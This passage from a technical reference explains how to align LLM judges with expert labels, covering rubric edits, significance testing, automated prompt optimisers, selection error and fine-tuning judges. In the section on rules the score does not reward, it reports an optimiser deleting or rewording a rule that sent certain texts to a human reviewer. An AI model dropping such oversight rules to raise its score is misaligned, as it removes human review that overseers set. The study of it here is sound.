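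Labelling errors need to be corrected fairly. The four annotators in the study by Kochelka and colleagues discussed every unclear case, added their decision to the guidelines and then rechecked all the scores against the completed guidelines. Rechecking only the disagreements takes less work, but then every corrected label moves towards the judge's score. The expert should therefore regrade these cases blind, mixed with some on which the expert and the judge agreed.

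### A worked edit

This invented case uses the prompt for grading dietary advice from the beginning of this reference. A patient asks, "How can I get more iron without eating meat?" The AI system replies with eleven suggestions in plain language, from eating lentils to cooking in a cast-iron pan.

The judge gives the answer a 3 for clarity because "every suggestion is easy to follow and the patient has plenty to do". The dietitian gives it a 2 and writes, "Each tip is fine, but there are eleven and nothing shows where to start. Most of my patients would do none of them."

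The rubric already requires that the reader "knows what to do next", so no criterion is missing. The judge accepted any list of actions as a next step, while the dietitian wanted a starting point. The boundary between scores of 2 and 3 is vague.

| Version | Rubric line for a score of 3 |
|---|---|
| Original | A reader without medical training can follow every sentence and knows what to do next. |
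| After one edit | A reader without medical training can follow every sentence and knows which step to take first. An answer that lists several items without an order gets at most 2. |
| After a correction | A reader without medical training can follow every sentence and knows which step to take first. An answer that recommends several changes without showing where to start gets at most 2. A list of foods to choose from can still get 3. |

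Suppose the first new version fixes this case and three similar ones but causes errors in two others. In one of those two, a patient asked which snacks are low in salt and received a list of eight. The dietitian had given that answer a 3, since the patient can pick just one. The corrected line distinguishes changes a patient has to make from foods a patient can choose between, and with it the judge gets all six cases right.

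The line does not mention iron or the number eleven, because a rule that specific would only help with this one question. The description of a score of 2 also needs changing, because it still covers only answers with an unexplained term or step. An answer with eleven clear but unordered tips would fit neither score. Rohlfs and colleagues check every edited rubric for such contradictions before using it.

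### Results in practice

Evidently AI's *How to align LLM judge with human labels* (2025), a tutorial by a company that makes evaluation software, shows how much a short edit can appear to achieve. The judge sorted 50 AI-written code reviews into good and bad. The original rubric called a review good when it was "actionable and constructive" and bad when it was "non-actionable or overly critical". With GPT-4o mini as the judge, 67% of the verdicts matched the expert's. The expert agreed with every "bad" verdict, but the judge missed most of the reviews the expert had labelled bad.

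The developers then read the expert's comments and described bad reviews in more detail in the prompt. A bad review might be vague, offer only praise, sound harsh or raise a concern without explaining what to do about it. Agreement rose to 96%, and then to 98% when they added "Always explain your reasoning," though the second gain was a single review. They tested the prompt on the same reviews they had used to revise it, so its agreement on new reviews is unknown. With the same prompt, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 72%.

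Kochelka and colleagues did test their prompt on separate data. They tuned it with DeepSeek on 540 labelled sentences, froze it, and then used it to label another 108 sentences chosen in the same way. The table shows agreement with the human scores, which range from 1 to 5.

| Judge, all with the same prompt | Weighted kappa, 540 tuning cases | Weighted kappa, 108 held-out cases | Exact agreement, tuning | Exact agreement, held-out |
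|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.555 | 0.350 | 54.8% | 48.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 | 67.6% | 70.4% |

They suspect that the prompt overfitted, correcting DeepSeek's mistakes on the tuning cases without giving it a standard that worked on other cases. The size of the loss is uncertain, because with only 108 held-out cases, a 6.7-point difference in exact agreement could be due to chance. But the other models did better than DeepSeek on both sets, even though they weren't used in the tuning. Replacing the model improved agreement far more than another round of edits could be expected to.

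The choice of judge also affected the study's conclusion. AI systems scored 0.177 points lower on faithfulness to false facts than to true ones when DeepSeek was the judge, but only 0.049 points lower when Kimi was.

A judge can agree with humans that an output is bad but reject it for the wrong reason. Netflix uses LLM judges to check short texts that explain why a viewer might like a film or series. A rejected text goes back to the model that wrote it, together with the judge's reason, so a wrong reason leads to a useless revision.

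Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, count it as an error when the judge correctly rejects a text but gives the wrong reason. They began with about 900 labelled texts, and human raters had written a reason for every fail. One model compares the judge's reasons with the human ones, and on 300 pairs its conclusions matched those of human raters 98.6% of the time. Another model reads the errors and rewrites the rubric. The cycle repeats until the judge meets its targets for catching bad texts, passing good ones and giving the right reasons, or the maximum number of rounds is reached.

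Kong and colleagues compared this method with a simpler one that used the wrong verdicts without the reasons, on three criteria and eight random splits of the data. On one criterion, the simpler method made the judge worse in every round, while the method with reasons improved it. On another, the original rubric had little room for improvement, and the two methods did equally well. On the third, using reasons helped the judge catch more bad texts but also made it reject more good ones.

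Netflix summarised the work in a post on 14 October 2026. According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology blog, the post reports no difference between the methods on two of the three criteria, so the clear benefit is limited to the third. A model writes these edits, but people who edit by hand can use the same idea by reading some of the cases that both the judge and the expert marked as fails. At Netflix, a person must approve a rubric change before it takes effect, and the old version remains available.

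### Edits that break other cases

A new rule in the prompt applies to every case, so it can make the judge wrong on cases it previously graded correctly. Developers call this a regression. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested how common additions to a prompt affect different tasks, with 30 cases per task. Adding general rules to the end of the prompt raised the score of Qwen 2.5, a small language model, from 4 to 22 on extracting structured data, but lowered it from 26 to 9 on answering questions from given sources.

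The effect also depended on the model. On answering from sources, the same rules raised Llama 3's score from 19 to 22. Commey also tried explicitly telling the models to keep to the required format and sources, but Qwen's score on that task still dropped from 26 to 21, and Llama's from 19 to 16.

These were prompts for doing tasks, and fixed programs graded the results, so the figures do not show how often edits to a judge prompt cause regressions. But a judge prompt also combines several requirements in one text, and strengthening one can weaken another.

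Edits often push a judge in one direction. A developer who keeps finding bad answers that the judge passed will keep adding reasons to fail, until the judge rejects good answers too. *AutoRefine* (2026), an automated method for judges of computer code, pairs every new reason to fail with a reason to pass. A person editing by hand can do the same.

MagicSchool's edits made the judges more lenient, which carried the opposite risk of missing real failures. Rohlfs and colleagues built a set of 570 severe failures, with 12 to 79 for each judge, and ran the judges on it after every change. The final judges caught all 570. Over the same period, the share of flags that pointed to real failures rose from 0.6% (24 of 4,002) to 49% (43 of 88). The edits were only partly responsible, since the team also switched some models and, for most judges, counted a fail only if several runs all agreed.

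The set of 12 severe failures gives limited protection. A judge that catches only about 74% of such failures could still catch all 12. The team also deliberately made the failures obvious, so the softer rubrics could pass this test and still miss milder ones.

### Testing whether an edit helped

An edit may, by luck, repair more cases than it breaks. Suppose a developer runs the old and new prompts on the same 200 cases, and the edit repairs 14 and breaks 6. Agreement rises by eight cases, or 4 percentage points. The other 180 cases provide no evidence about which prompt is better, because both prompts get them right or both get them wrong.

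The exact McNemar test therefore uses only the 20 cases that changed. If the edit made no difference to accuracy, each of these would be as likely to be a repair as a break, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that 20 tosses split at least as unevenly as 14 to 6, in either direction:

p = 2 × [C(20,14) + C(20,15) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = 2 × 60,460 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.12

Here C(20,14) is the number of ways to choose 14 of the 20 cases. An edit that made no difference would produce a result this uneven about 12% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The same gain can be much stronger evidence if the edit breaks nothing or if there are more cases.

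| Cases | Repaired | Broken | Gain | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14 | 6 | 4 points | 0.12 |
| 200 | 15 | 5 | 5 points | 0.04 |
| 200 | 8 | 0 | 4 points | 0.008 |
| 400 | 28 | 12 | 4 points | 0.02 |

The test also helps interpret Commey's results. Qwen's drop from 26 to 9 gives a p-value below 0.001 whatever the mix of repairs and breaks. Llama's drop from 19 to 16 could easily be chance, since even three breaks and no repairs would give a p-value of 0.25.

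Some of the verdicts may have changed for reasons other than the edit. When Kochelka and colleagues ran the same prompt twice, 11.1% of DeepSeek's scores and 8.9% of Kimi's changed, compared with 10% of the verdicts in the example. Pass/fail verdicts usually vary less than scores from 1 to 5, but a developer should run the old prompt twice to measure how much its verdicts vary before explaining each repair and break.

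The test should use the choosing set, because the developer wrote the edit to fix particular refining cases. Testing many edits on the choosing set still produces false successes. Among 20 useless edits, one may well have a p-value below the 5% threshold by chance.

Few developers have enough cases to confirm a small improvement. If an edit really fixes 7% of cases and breaks 3%, a developer needs about 500 cases for an 80% chance of getting a p-value below 0.05. Commey gives a similar rough guideline of 400 to 600 cases for a change of five points.

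A p-value of 0.12 therefore does not show that the edit is useless. Keeping the new rule is reasonable if the expert confirms that it is part of their standard, but if the developer only guessed at it, it is better to undo the edit and keep the prompt short. When two versions of a rubric did equally well, Rohlfs and colleagues chose the cheaper one, or the one with the smaller change if they cost the same.

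### When to stop

Refining the prompt by hand becomes less productive as the judge improves. If the judge agrees with the expert on 90% of the 60 cases used for refining, only six disagreements remain, and they may have six different causes. The developer then needs more labels to find out which problems are common.

Editing should stop when agreement keeps rising on the refining set but not on the choosing set, or when each edit breaks about as many cases as it fixes. It should also stop when most of the remaining disagreements are over cases that divide the experts themselves, because a more precise rule would then only favour one expert over another.

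Sometimes the prompt already contains the right rule, but the judge does not apply it consistently. Stating the rule more forcefully may help once or twice. After that, a stronger model is a better option, as the results with Kimi and Claude suggest. If the judge assesses the individual qualities correctly but weighs them wrongly, changing the weights may work better than adding another rule. Rohlfs and colleagues could not make five other judges precise enough, even with prompt edits, repeated runs and a choice of models.

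A developer could also use a program to search for better wording, but a person learns more from the disagreements. The program usually scores each prompt by its agreement with the labels, so if a label is wrong, it will search for wording that reproduces the mistake. A person can notice that the label needs correcting, that the judge lacks a fact or that the product is at fault. At Meta, for example, Luo and Gao separate failures of the chat agent from cases where the business never supplied the information the agent needed.

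People may also find problems that agreement figures don't show. FORSMILE reports that Netflix's weekly reviews found texts that met a criterion with a single empty adjective, such as "exciting", and others that met every criterion but were of no use to the viewer. When such a pattern recurred, the experts revised the guidelines that both the human raters and the judges follow. They solved some problems without changing the judge, for instance by no longer comparing new titles with certain types of programme.

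## Letting a program rewrite the prompt

A prompt optimiser is a program that repeatedly reads disagreements, edits the prompt and tests it, without a person. A language model proposes the new wording, and the program keeps the prompts that score best against human labels, which it still needs.

A program can test far more prompts than a person can, which helps because small changes in wording can have unpredictable effects. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran their optimiser in reverse to look for a prompt that would lower accuracy while still describing the task correctly. The program inserted facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into an instruction for competition mathematics. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, and most of its replies ended with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of an answer.

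### The common algorithm

Most optimisers follow roughly these steps:

1. Run the judge with the current prompt on a batch of cases from the refining set.
2. Collect the cases on which its verdict differs from the human label, together with the judge's reasons and any critiques from the expert.
3. Show these errors and the current prompt to a language model, and ask what is wrong with the prompt.
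4. Have the model write one or more revised prompts.
5. Score each revision on the choosing set.
6. Keep the best prompt, or several good ones, and drop the rest.
7. Repeat until the scores stop rising or the budget runs out.

The developer then runs the final prompt once on the held-out set.

The model that writes the revisions can be stronger than the judge. Pan, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, used OpenAI's o3 to write prompts for smaller judges. They told o3 to change the prompt as little as possible and never to copy a failed case into it.

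Running twenty rounds of four revisions, each scored on 100 cases, takes 8,000 judge calls in step 5 alone. Later rounds usually contribute much less than early ones. In *SPLICE*, Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026) optimised a prompt for classifying the sentiment of short texts. In the second round, 92% of the revisions scored higher than the prompt they came from, compared with only 8–17% in the fourth and fifth rounds.

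### Written criticism as a gradient

Ordinary training adjusts a model's numerical settings, p, to reduce its error, L(p). Each update is p′ = p − η∇L(p). The gradient ∇L(p) gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, so subtracting a small multiple of it, set by η, reduces the error. This does not work on the words of a prompt, because a word cannot be moved 1% of the way towards another word.

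ProTeGi (2023) and TextGrad (2024) replace the gradient with written criticism. A language model might read a batch of errors and write, "The prompt allows any list of actions to count as a next step." A second call revises the prompt to address the criticism. Pan and colleagues write this update as p′ = Update(p, {xᵢ, yᵢ, ŷᵢ}), where xᵢ is a case, yᵢ its human label and ŷᵢ the judge's verdict. A small enough gradient step reduces the error, but a revision based on written criticism may increase it, so the program has to test every revision.

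The criticism also depends on which errors the model is shown. Pan and colleagues got the best results with about 10 to 15 errors per batch. With fewer, the new rule may fit only those cases. Acharya and colleagues show the model successes as well as failures and ask it what the revision should preserve, which addresses the risk of breaking cases the judge already grades correctly.

The methods also differ in which prompts they revise. TextGrad always revises the best prompt so far. ProTeGi keeps several of the best, an approach called beam search, and uses more of its test calls on the promising ones.

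### GEPA and Pareto selection

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, keeps a pool of prompts. In each round, it picks one prompt and runs it on a small batch of refining cases. A language model reads the outputs, scores and any written feedback, then revises the prompt. If the revision beats the original on the same batch, GEPA scores it on the whole choosing set and adds it to the pool. This first check avoids hundreds of calls on revisions that are clearly worse. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the choosing set.

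The written feedback can include a person's explanation of each label, so critiques like those Phillip Carter wrote for Honeycomb can go straight into the optimiser.

GEPA differs most from other methods in how it picks the next prompt to revise. In the invented example below, a judge scores four cases with each of three prompts for grading dietary advice. The answers in cases 1 to 3 contain unexplained medical terms, and the answer in case 4 gives a long list of changes without saying where to start. A 1 means the judge's score matched the dietitian's.

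| Prompt | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: defines "unexplained term" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B: asks which step comes first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C: asks for strict grading | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

GEPA first lists the prompts with the top score on each case: A and C on cases 1 and 2, A on case 3, and B on case 4. It then removes every prompt that another dominates, meaning that the other scores at least as well on every case and better on at least one. A dominates C, so GEPA removes C. Of the remaining prompts, A has the top score on three cases and B on one, so GEPA revises A with a probability of 3/4 and B with 1/4.

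Prompt C has twice B's average but gets no case right that A gets wrong. The program keeps prompt B because only B contains the rule that case 4 needs, and adding a rule about medical terms to it might get all four cases right. A program that always revised the prompt with the best average would keep revising A and might never find the rule about the first step.

However, a prompt can get the top score on a case by luck or because the label is wrong. GEPA will then waste some of its budget revising that prompt, but will not return it unless its average score is also the highest in the pool.

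In tests by Agrawal and colleagues with the small model Qwen3 8B, this selection method raised the average score on four tasks by 12.4 points. Always revising the best prompt raised it by 6.1 points, and keeping the best four raised it by 5.1. GEPA can also merge two successful systems by taking some prompts from each, but this does not help a judge that has only one prompt.

### Searching over parts, examples and stored feedback

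Some optimisers treat the prompt as a set of slots and search for the best combination of contents. With three versions of the task description, four rubrics, five sets of examples and two output formats, there are 3 × 4 × 5 × 2 = 120 possible prompts. MIPROv2 has a model write a fixed pool of instructions, then uses Bayesian optimisation to predict from the scores so far which combinations are worth testing next. Heuristic prompting strategy search (HPSS) applies slot-based search specifically to LLM judges.

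A person can review every part before the search starts, which is harder when a model keeps rewriting the whole text. But no combination will contain the experts' criterion if none of the four rubrics does.

The examples in a prompt are well suited to automated search because they can come from cases the team has already labelled. There are 91,390 ways to choose four examples from 40 labelled cases, even ignoring their order, so a program can test only a small sample. Examples also make every call longer. GEPA's prompts, which contain instructions but usually no worked examples, were up to 9.2 times shorter than those from MIPROv2.

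Adding examples to the prompt does not reliably help a judge. Snowflake's *Eval-Guided Optimization of LLM Judges for the RAG Triad* reports that the examples chosen by optimisers from DSPy, a widely used software library, did not seem to generalise to new inputs. *Auto-Prompt Ensemble for LLM Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a GPT-4o judge on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences. The judge agreed with those preferences 82.0% of the time with examples in its prompt, compared with 87.2% with a standard prompt.

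A feedback memory stores many labelled cases with the experts' critiques and retrieves the most relevant ones each time the judge runs, rather than using the same examples for every case. Databricks' MemAlign (2026) takes this approach. In a simple version, a model converts the stored cases and the new case into vectors, and the program adds to the prompt the few stored cases whose vectors are closest to the new case's. When the judge grades an answer about low-salt snacks, for example, it might see the dietitian's comment that a patient can pick just one item from a list of foods.

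An expert can correct such a judge by adding one comment, without another round of optimisation. But a wrong label can directly affect the verdict on every similar case, and two cases may look alike without raising the same issue. The prompt also changes from case to case, so there is no single final text to review.

### Choosing which cases to label

An optimiser can also help a team decide which outputs an expert should review. *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge through Active-Sampling-based Prompt Optimization* (Zhen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for judges of an AI health coach at Samsung. The method starts with no labels. In each round, the program picks a small batch of cases, people label them, and a model revises the prompt based on where the judge disagreed with the new labels.

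The program prioritises cases on which the judge seems uncertain. It measures uncertainty by adding the variance of the judge's scores across four temperatures, which control how random its output is, to the variance across five rephrasings of the input. Scores of 2, 2, 2 and 2 at the four temperatures have a variance of zero, while scores of 1, 2, 3 and 2 have a variance of 0.5. To avoid a batch of near-duplicates, the program also groups the cases by meaning and spreads its choices across the groups. It picks the batch that maximises λ × U + (1 − λ) × H, where U is the total uncertainty, H measures how evenly the batch covers the groups, and λ sets the balance between them.

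Zhen and colleagues tested the method on the coach's answers and on machine-written summaries, with Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large 2, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. They measured the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the judge's score and the human score. With human labels for 16% of the training cases, the method reached about the same error as random or density-based sampling did with 32–50%.

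In some runs, the error rose again in later rounds as the prompt became too closely tailored to the labelled cases. Zhen and colleagues recommend stopping after about five rounds, but they had no separate set of cases for choosing when to stop.

This method can also miss a judge's most consistent mistakes. If the judge gives a case the same wrong score every time, the variance is zero and the case looks unimportant. Labelling some random cases in each round would catch at least some of these mistakes.

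### Results for judges

A program can sometimes use a judge's errors to find a criterion that the human raters care about but the judge misses. Auto-Prompt Ensemble started with a GPT-4o judge and 500 labelled pairs of answers. The judge picked the wrong answer in 92 of these pairs. For each error, GPT-4o proposed a new criterion with its own rubric, then tried again, up to ten times, until the criterion led the judge to the right answer. Li and colleagues removed vague criteria and kept the 16 that corrected the most errors.

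For a new pair, the judge gives its usual verdict and also compares the answers once on each of the 16 criteria, casting one vote per criterion. The result of this vote replaces the usual verdict only if one answer leads by more than four votes, which means at least 11 to 5. Li and colleagues chose this threshold on another 200 labelled pairs.

On 1,000 new pairs, agreement rose from 83.0% to 86.2%. A simple majority vote of 16 judgements reached 84.5%, so voting without the learned criteria gave nearly half of the gain. On RewardBench, which was not used to find the criteria, agreement rose from 87.2% to 90.5%. Without the threshold, the jury's agreement there was 86.8%, slightly worse than the original judge's. Even with the threshold, agreement fell from 96.6% to 92.8% on one group of pairs that the judge had already handled well. The method also takes 17 calls per pair instead of one.

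Acharya and colleagues optimised a rubric for grading chat answers on five criteria from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings. Across six judge models, the average rank correlation with the ratings rose from 0.555 to 0.674. Under the final rubric, the judge could not lower the overall score just because an answer was simple or short. Before giving a 3, it had to name a central factual claim that was clearly wrong, and if it could not, it had to give a 4. A human editor might well have added these rules after reading the cases where the judge and the human raters disagreed.

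These correlations come from the same 400 cases that the program used to choose the rubric, so part of the gain may be luck. Luck is unlikely to explain all of it, because a simpler method also chose the rubric that scored best on those cases and did worse. It wrote up to 15 rubrics without feedback, and its choices averaged at most 0.546, below the starting rubric.

Pan and colleagues worked on judges of images. Showing a model many wrongly judged images at once makes it reason less well about them, so they replaced each image with a written description. But a general description may leave out the flaw that mattered to the human rater, such as a distorted hand. They therefore optimised the prompt for describing images together with the judge prompt. In an inner loop, the program tries several description prompts and keeps the one that leads to the best revision of the judge prompt. The outer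 loop then adopts that revision and starts again.

With 110 labelled images, this raised a Llama 4 judge's F1 score for recognising unsafe images from 0.65 to 0.89, while the best competing optimiser reached 0.72. F1 combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. On the other three datasets, the same judge gained between 0.05 and 0.18, and the best competitor scored the same or at most 0.01 lower. The starting prompts were only one or two sentences long, and the one for unsafe images was just "Is this ad image safe or unsafe?", so a careful human edit might have achieved much of the same improvement.

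Snowflake started with more developed prompts, and the standard optimisers from DSPy and TextGrad failed to improve its GPT-4o judges. For the judge that checks whether a source supports a statement, TextGrad's criticisms of different batches led to conflicting changes to the prompt, and it was unclear what the score should reward. The developers then looked for a group of cases with one consistent problem. On one of the benchmark's eleven datasets, the judge was especially likely to accept unsupported statements, so they ran TextGrad on that dataset alone, with a score that penalised this mistake most heavily.

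After 15 rounds, the program had added just two sentences, an instruction to give high scores only when there was clear supporting evidence and an instruction to consider indirect evidence too. On about 11,000 held-out cases, the number of statements the judge wrongly accepted fell from 2,504 to 1,088, while the number it wrongly rejected rose from 561 to 624. F1 increased from 0.723 to 0.808. The same approach raised F1 by less for Snowflake's two other judges, from 0.620 to 0.644 and from 0.754 to 0.789.

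| Experiment | Judge | Human labels used | Baseline | Result | Cases used for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active choice of cases (Zhen and colleagues) | Gemini 1.5 Pro and three others | 16% of training cases | Other sampling methods, with 32–50% labelled | Similar error | Separate test set |
| Auto-Prompt Ensemble, new pairs | GPT-4o | 700 pairs | 83.0% agreement | 86.2% | 1,000 separate pairs |
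| Auto-Prompt Ensemble, RewardBench | GPT-4o | The same 700 pairs | 87.2% agreement | 90.5% | A different benchmark |
| SPLICE, HelpSteer2 | Six models | 400 for choosing, plus batches of 64 for criticism | Correlation 0.555 | 0.674 | The 400 choosing cases |
| Two-level optimisation, unsafe images | Llama 4 Maverick | 110 images | F1 0.65 | 0.89 | 110 separate images |
| Snowflake, support for statements | GPT-4o | Usually a few hundred for training, plus cases for choosing | F1 0.723 | 0.808 | About 11,000 separate cases |

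### Rules that the score does not reward

An optimiser improves only what its score measures, and it may sacrifice other parts of the prompt. Acharya and colleagues tested this by adding a rule to a prompt for classifying sentiment. The rule required any text that mentioned "film" or "movie" to go to a human reviewer instead of being labelled. The score counted only correct labels, so obeying the rule lost points on the 26% of texts it covered.

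With the original prompt, the model followed the rule 96.5% of the time. When the optimiser could edit the whole prompt, section by section, it deleted or reworded the rule in 98% of the prompts it tried. Adding an instruction not to edit the rule stopped the deletions, but 73% of the prompts still contained a reworded version. In both cases, the model followed the rule at most 1.4% of the time with the final prompts. Locking the rule's text worked better, but the model still followed the rule only 66.8% of the time, probably because edits elsewhere in the prompt weakened its effect.

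A prompt for judging dietary advice might include a rule to refer any case that mentions chest pain to a clinician, while the labels cover only clarity. Keeping that rule would not raise the prompt's score, so an optimiser might drop it. The developer can lock the rule's wording and include chest-pain cases in the score, then check the final prompt on further chest-pain cases.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

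Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. In GRPO, a model tries a task many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. GRPO used LoRA and 24,000 runs per task, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. Both methods were tested on Qwen3 8B.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
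| Questions that require several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Finding evidence to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Protecting private data in requests | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Mixed mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six tasks and about six points higher on average. One likely reason is that GEPA received written feedback on what went wrong, while GRPO received only a score. GRPO's clear win on competition mathematics suggests that some skills are easier to train into the weights than to describe in a prompt.

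None of these tasks was judging. The comparison is also weak evidence about fine-tuning a judge on human labels, because a label gives the model the right verdict, so it does not have to find it by trial and error. GRPO might have improved with more training, since recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of runs. Training all the weights instead of using LoRA gave a similar result.

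### Selection error

The best of several prompts tends to look better on the choosing set than it really is, as in the earlier example with ten prompts. A program tests many more prompts than a person does, so it has more chances to find one that scores well by luck.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the size of this effect on a fresh set of cases. If all the prompts are equally accurate, their formula reduces to

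expected overstatement ≈ κ × √(d / 2n)

where n is the number of choosing cases and d is the share of cases that one prompt gets right and another gets wrong. The factor κ grows slowly with the number of prompts. It is about 1.03 for four prompts, 1.77 for 16 and 1.87 for 20.

Suppose 20 prompts are each truly 80% accurate. If their errors are independent, any two of them differ on 32% of cases. Revisions of the same prompt share many errors, so the table also shows the result when any two differ on only 10%.

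| Choosing cases | Apparent accuracy of the best prompt, independent errors | Apparent accuracy of the best prompt, 10% of cases differ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | About 90% | About 86% |
| 400 | About 84% | About 82% |

In every cell, the chosen prompt will be right on only 80% of new cases.

Hu and Tang tested this over 20 rounds. Small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' requests and solving school mathematics problems. In each round, the program scored four new prompts on the same choosing set and switched to the best one if it beat the current prompt. They measured real accuracy on a separate set of 600 cases. The final score on the choosing set was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 cases, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On the banking task with 16 cases, the score rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

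These were not judging tasks, but the calculation applies to any accuracy score. Established optimisers have the same problem. With 16 choosing cases, GEPA reported a gain of 18.8 points on the banking task, but the real gain was 1.2. The danger is greatest when the prompt is already good. Starting from its own best prompts, GEPA reported gains of 25 points on both sorting tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

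Acharya and colleagues found selection error in their sentiment experiment even when they used 300 cases to choose the prompt. The score on those cases rose from 54.0% to 59.9%, while accuracy on the test set went from 56.2% to 56.3%.

A stricter rule for accepting new prompts seems like an obvious remedy. Hu and Tang compared several rules with the "greedy" one, which accepts any prompt that scores higher than the current one. The table shows how real accuracy under each rule differed from that under the greedy rule at the end of the runs with 16 choosing cases.

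| Rule | When it accepts a new prompt | Result compared with greedy |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar | The paired test, in a one-sided form, gives a p-value below 0.05 | 7.4 and 12.3 points worse on sorting questions, with two model sizes |
| Bayesian | The estimated true gain is positive, given how often new prompts helped in a pilot run | 2.1 points worse on average (standard error 1.1) |
| Select, then confirm | The prompt wins on one half of the cases and then beats the current prompt on the other half | 1.6 points worse on average (standard error 1.2) |

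The difficulty is clearest with the McNemar rule. With 16 cases, a new prompt passes only if it repairs at least five and breaks none, a gain of 31 points. The first rewrite of a poor prompt is often a real improvement but seldom that large, so the rule usually rejects it. For the Bayesian and confirmation rules, the average differences are small enough to be due to chance, but neither rule showed a benefit.

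Greedy selection may also become stricter without any special rule, because once a prompt takes the lead with a score inflated by luck, later prompts have to beat that score. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It can protect against harmful changes, but it can also keep a lucky prompt in place when a better one comes along. Their experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

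A larger choosing set makes the score more reliable but does not always lead to a better prompt. On sorting questions, MIPROv2's real gain rose from 5.8 to 11.4 points when the set grew from 16 to 256 cases, while GEPA's stayed at about 19. With the same number of calls, GEPA built a pool of 91 prompts with the smaller set and nine with the larger one, and the wider search apparently made up for the noisier scores.

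The most reliable remedy is to measure the gain on cases the search did not use. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final prompts on 64 such cases, which took a tenth as many calls as the search. This removed the bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. An error of 5.7 points is still as large as many real improvements.

A team with 200 expert labels might split them, as suggested earlier, into 60 for refining, 40 for choosing and 100 for the final test. If an optimiser tries 20 prompts that are no better than the original and any two differ on 10% of cases, then by the formula the best will still appear to gain almost seven points on the 40 choosing cases. The team should therefore compare the old and new prompts on the 100 held-out cases before adopting the new one.

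## Fine-tuning a judge on human judgements

When a judge's prompt contains the right rule but the judge applies it inconsistently, a team can fine-tune the model on human labels instead of rewording the prompt.

Wolfe's *Finetuning LLM Judges for Evaluation* describes how the original MT-Bench study fine-tuned Vicuna-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on 20,000 human votes between pairs of chat answers. Fine-tuning made the model's verdicts much more accurate and much less biased by the order of the answers, but GPT-4 was still the better judge.

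### From labels to a trained judge

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a base model whose weights the team can train.
2. Put each labelled case into the format the judge will receive in use.
3. Obtain a written explanation for each label, if the judge is to give reasons.
4. Train on the refining set, and use the choosing set to decide when to stop.
5. Test the result once on the held-out set, next to the best prompted judge.

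The size of the base model strongly affects how often a judge agrees with people. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) tested six sizes of Qwen2.5 with the same prompt and no fine-tuning for judging. It compared their verdicts with people's votes, which could be ties. Agreement was 36% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 45% for 7 billion and 50% for 72 billion. Models below 7 billion did no better than a rule that always picks the longer answer. Fine-tuning can improve a small model considerably, but a small model needs more improvement than a large one to reach the same level of agreement.

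When formatting the cases, the team has to remove accidental clues to the right verdict. If the better answer usually comes first or is usually longer, the model can learn to judge by position or length. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore balanced their pairs so that the better answer was longer about half the time.

Most human labels come without an explanation that a model could learn from, so developers often have a stronger model write one. A program keeps the explanation only if its final verdict matches the person's. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each pair in both orders and kept only the cases it got right both times.

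This filter discards some useful labels. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang et al., 2026) started with 20,000 pairs that people had labelled and kept about 8,500, because its strong models did not reach the human verdict on the rest. Some of the discarded labels were probably mistakes, but the filter also removes the cases a domain judge most needs to learn, where people apply a standard that strong models don't. If GPT-4o consistently rates long dietary advice higher and the dietitian consistently prefers short advice, few of the dietitian's most informative labels will survive. Critiques that the experts wrote themselves avoid this problem.

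Qian and colleagues also measured how much explanations help by training the same model, Qwen3-14B, on four versions of the data. RM-Bench, the harder of the two tests, checks whether a judge notices small differences in content and ignores style.

| Training data | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 86.2% | 72.3% |
| Labels only | 87.8% | 76.3% |
| Explanations from one model | 88.1% | 77.6% |
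| Separate opinions from several models, with a majority vote | 88.5% | 78.6% |
| A discussion among several models | 89.5% | 83.8% |

Adding an explanation from a single model improved on labels alone by only 0.3 and 1.4 points. A team with labels but no explanations can therefore still train a useful judge, although users will not see explanations for its judgements.

### Three training objectives

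For the earlier question about getting more iron without eating meat, answer A lists eleven tips, answer B gives three steps in order, and the dietitian prefers B. The training method determines what kind of training example this labelled pair becomes.

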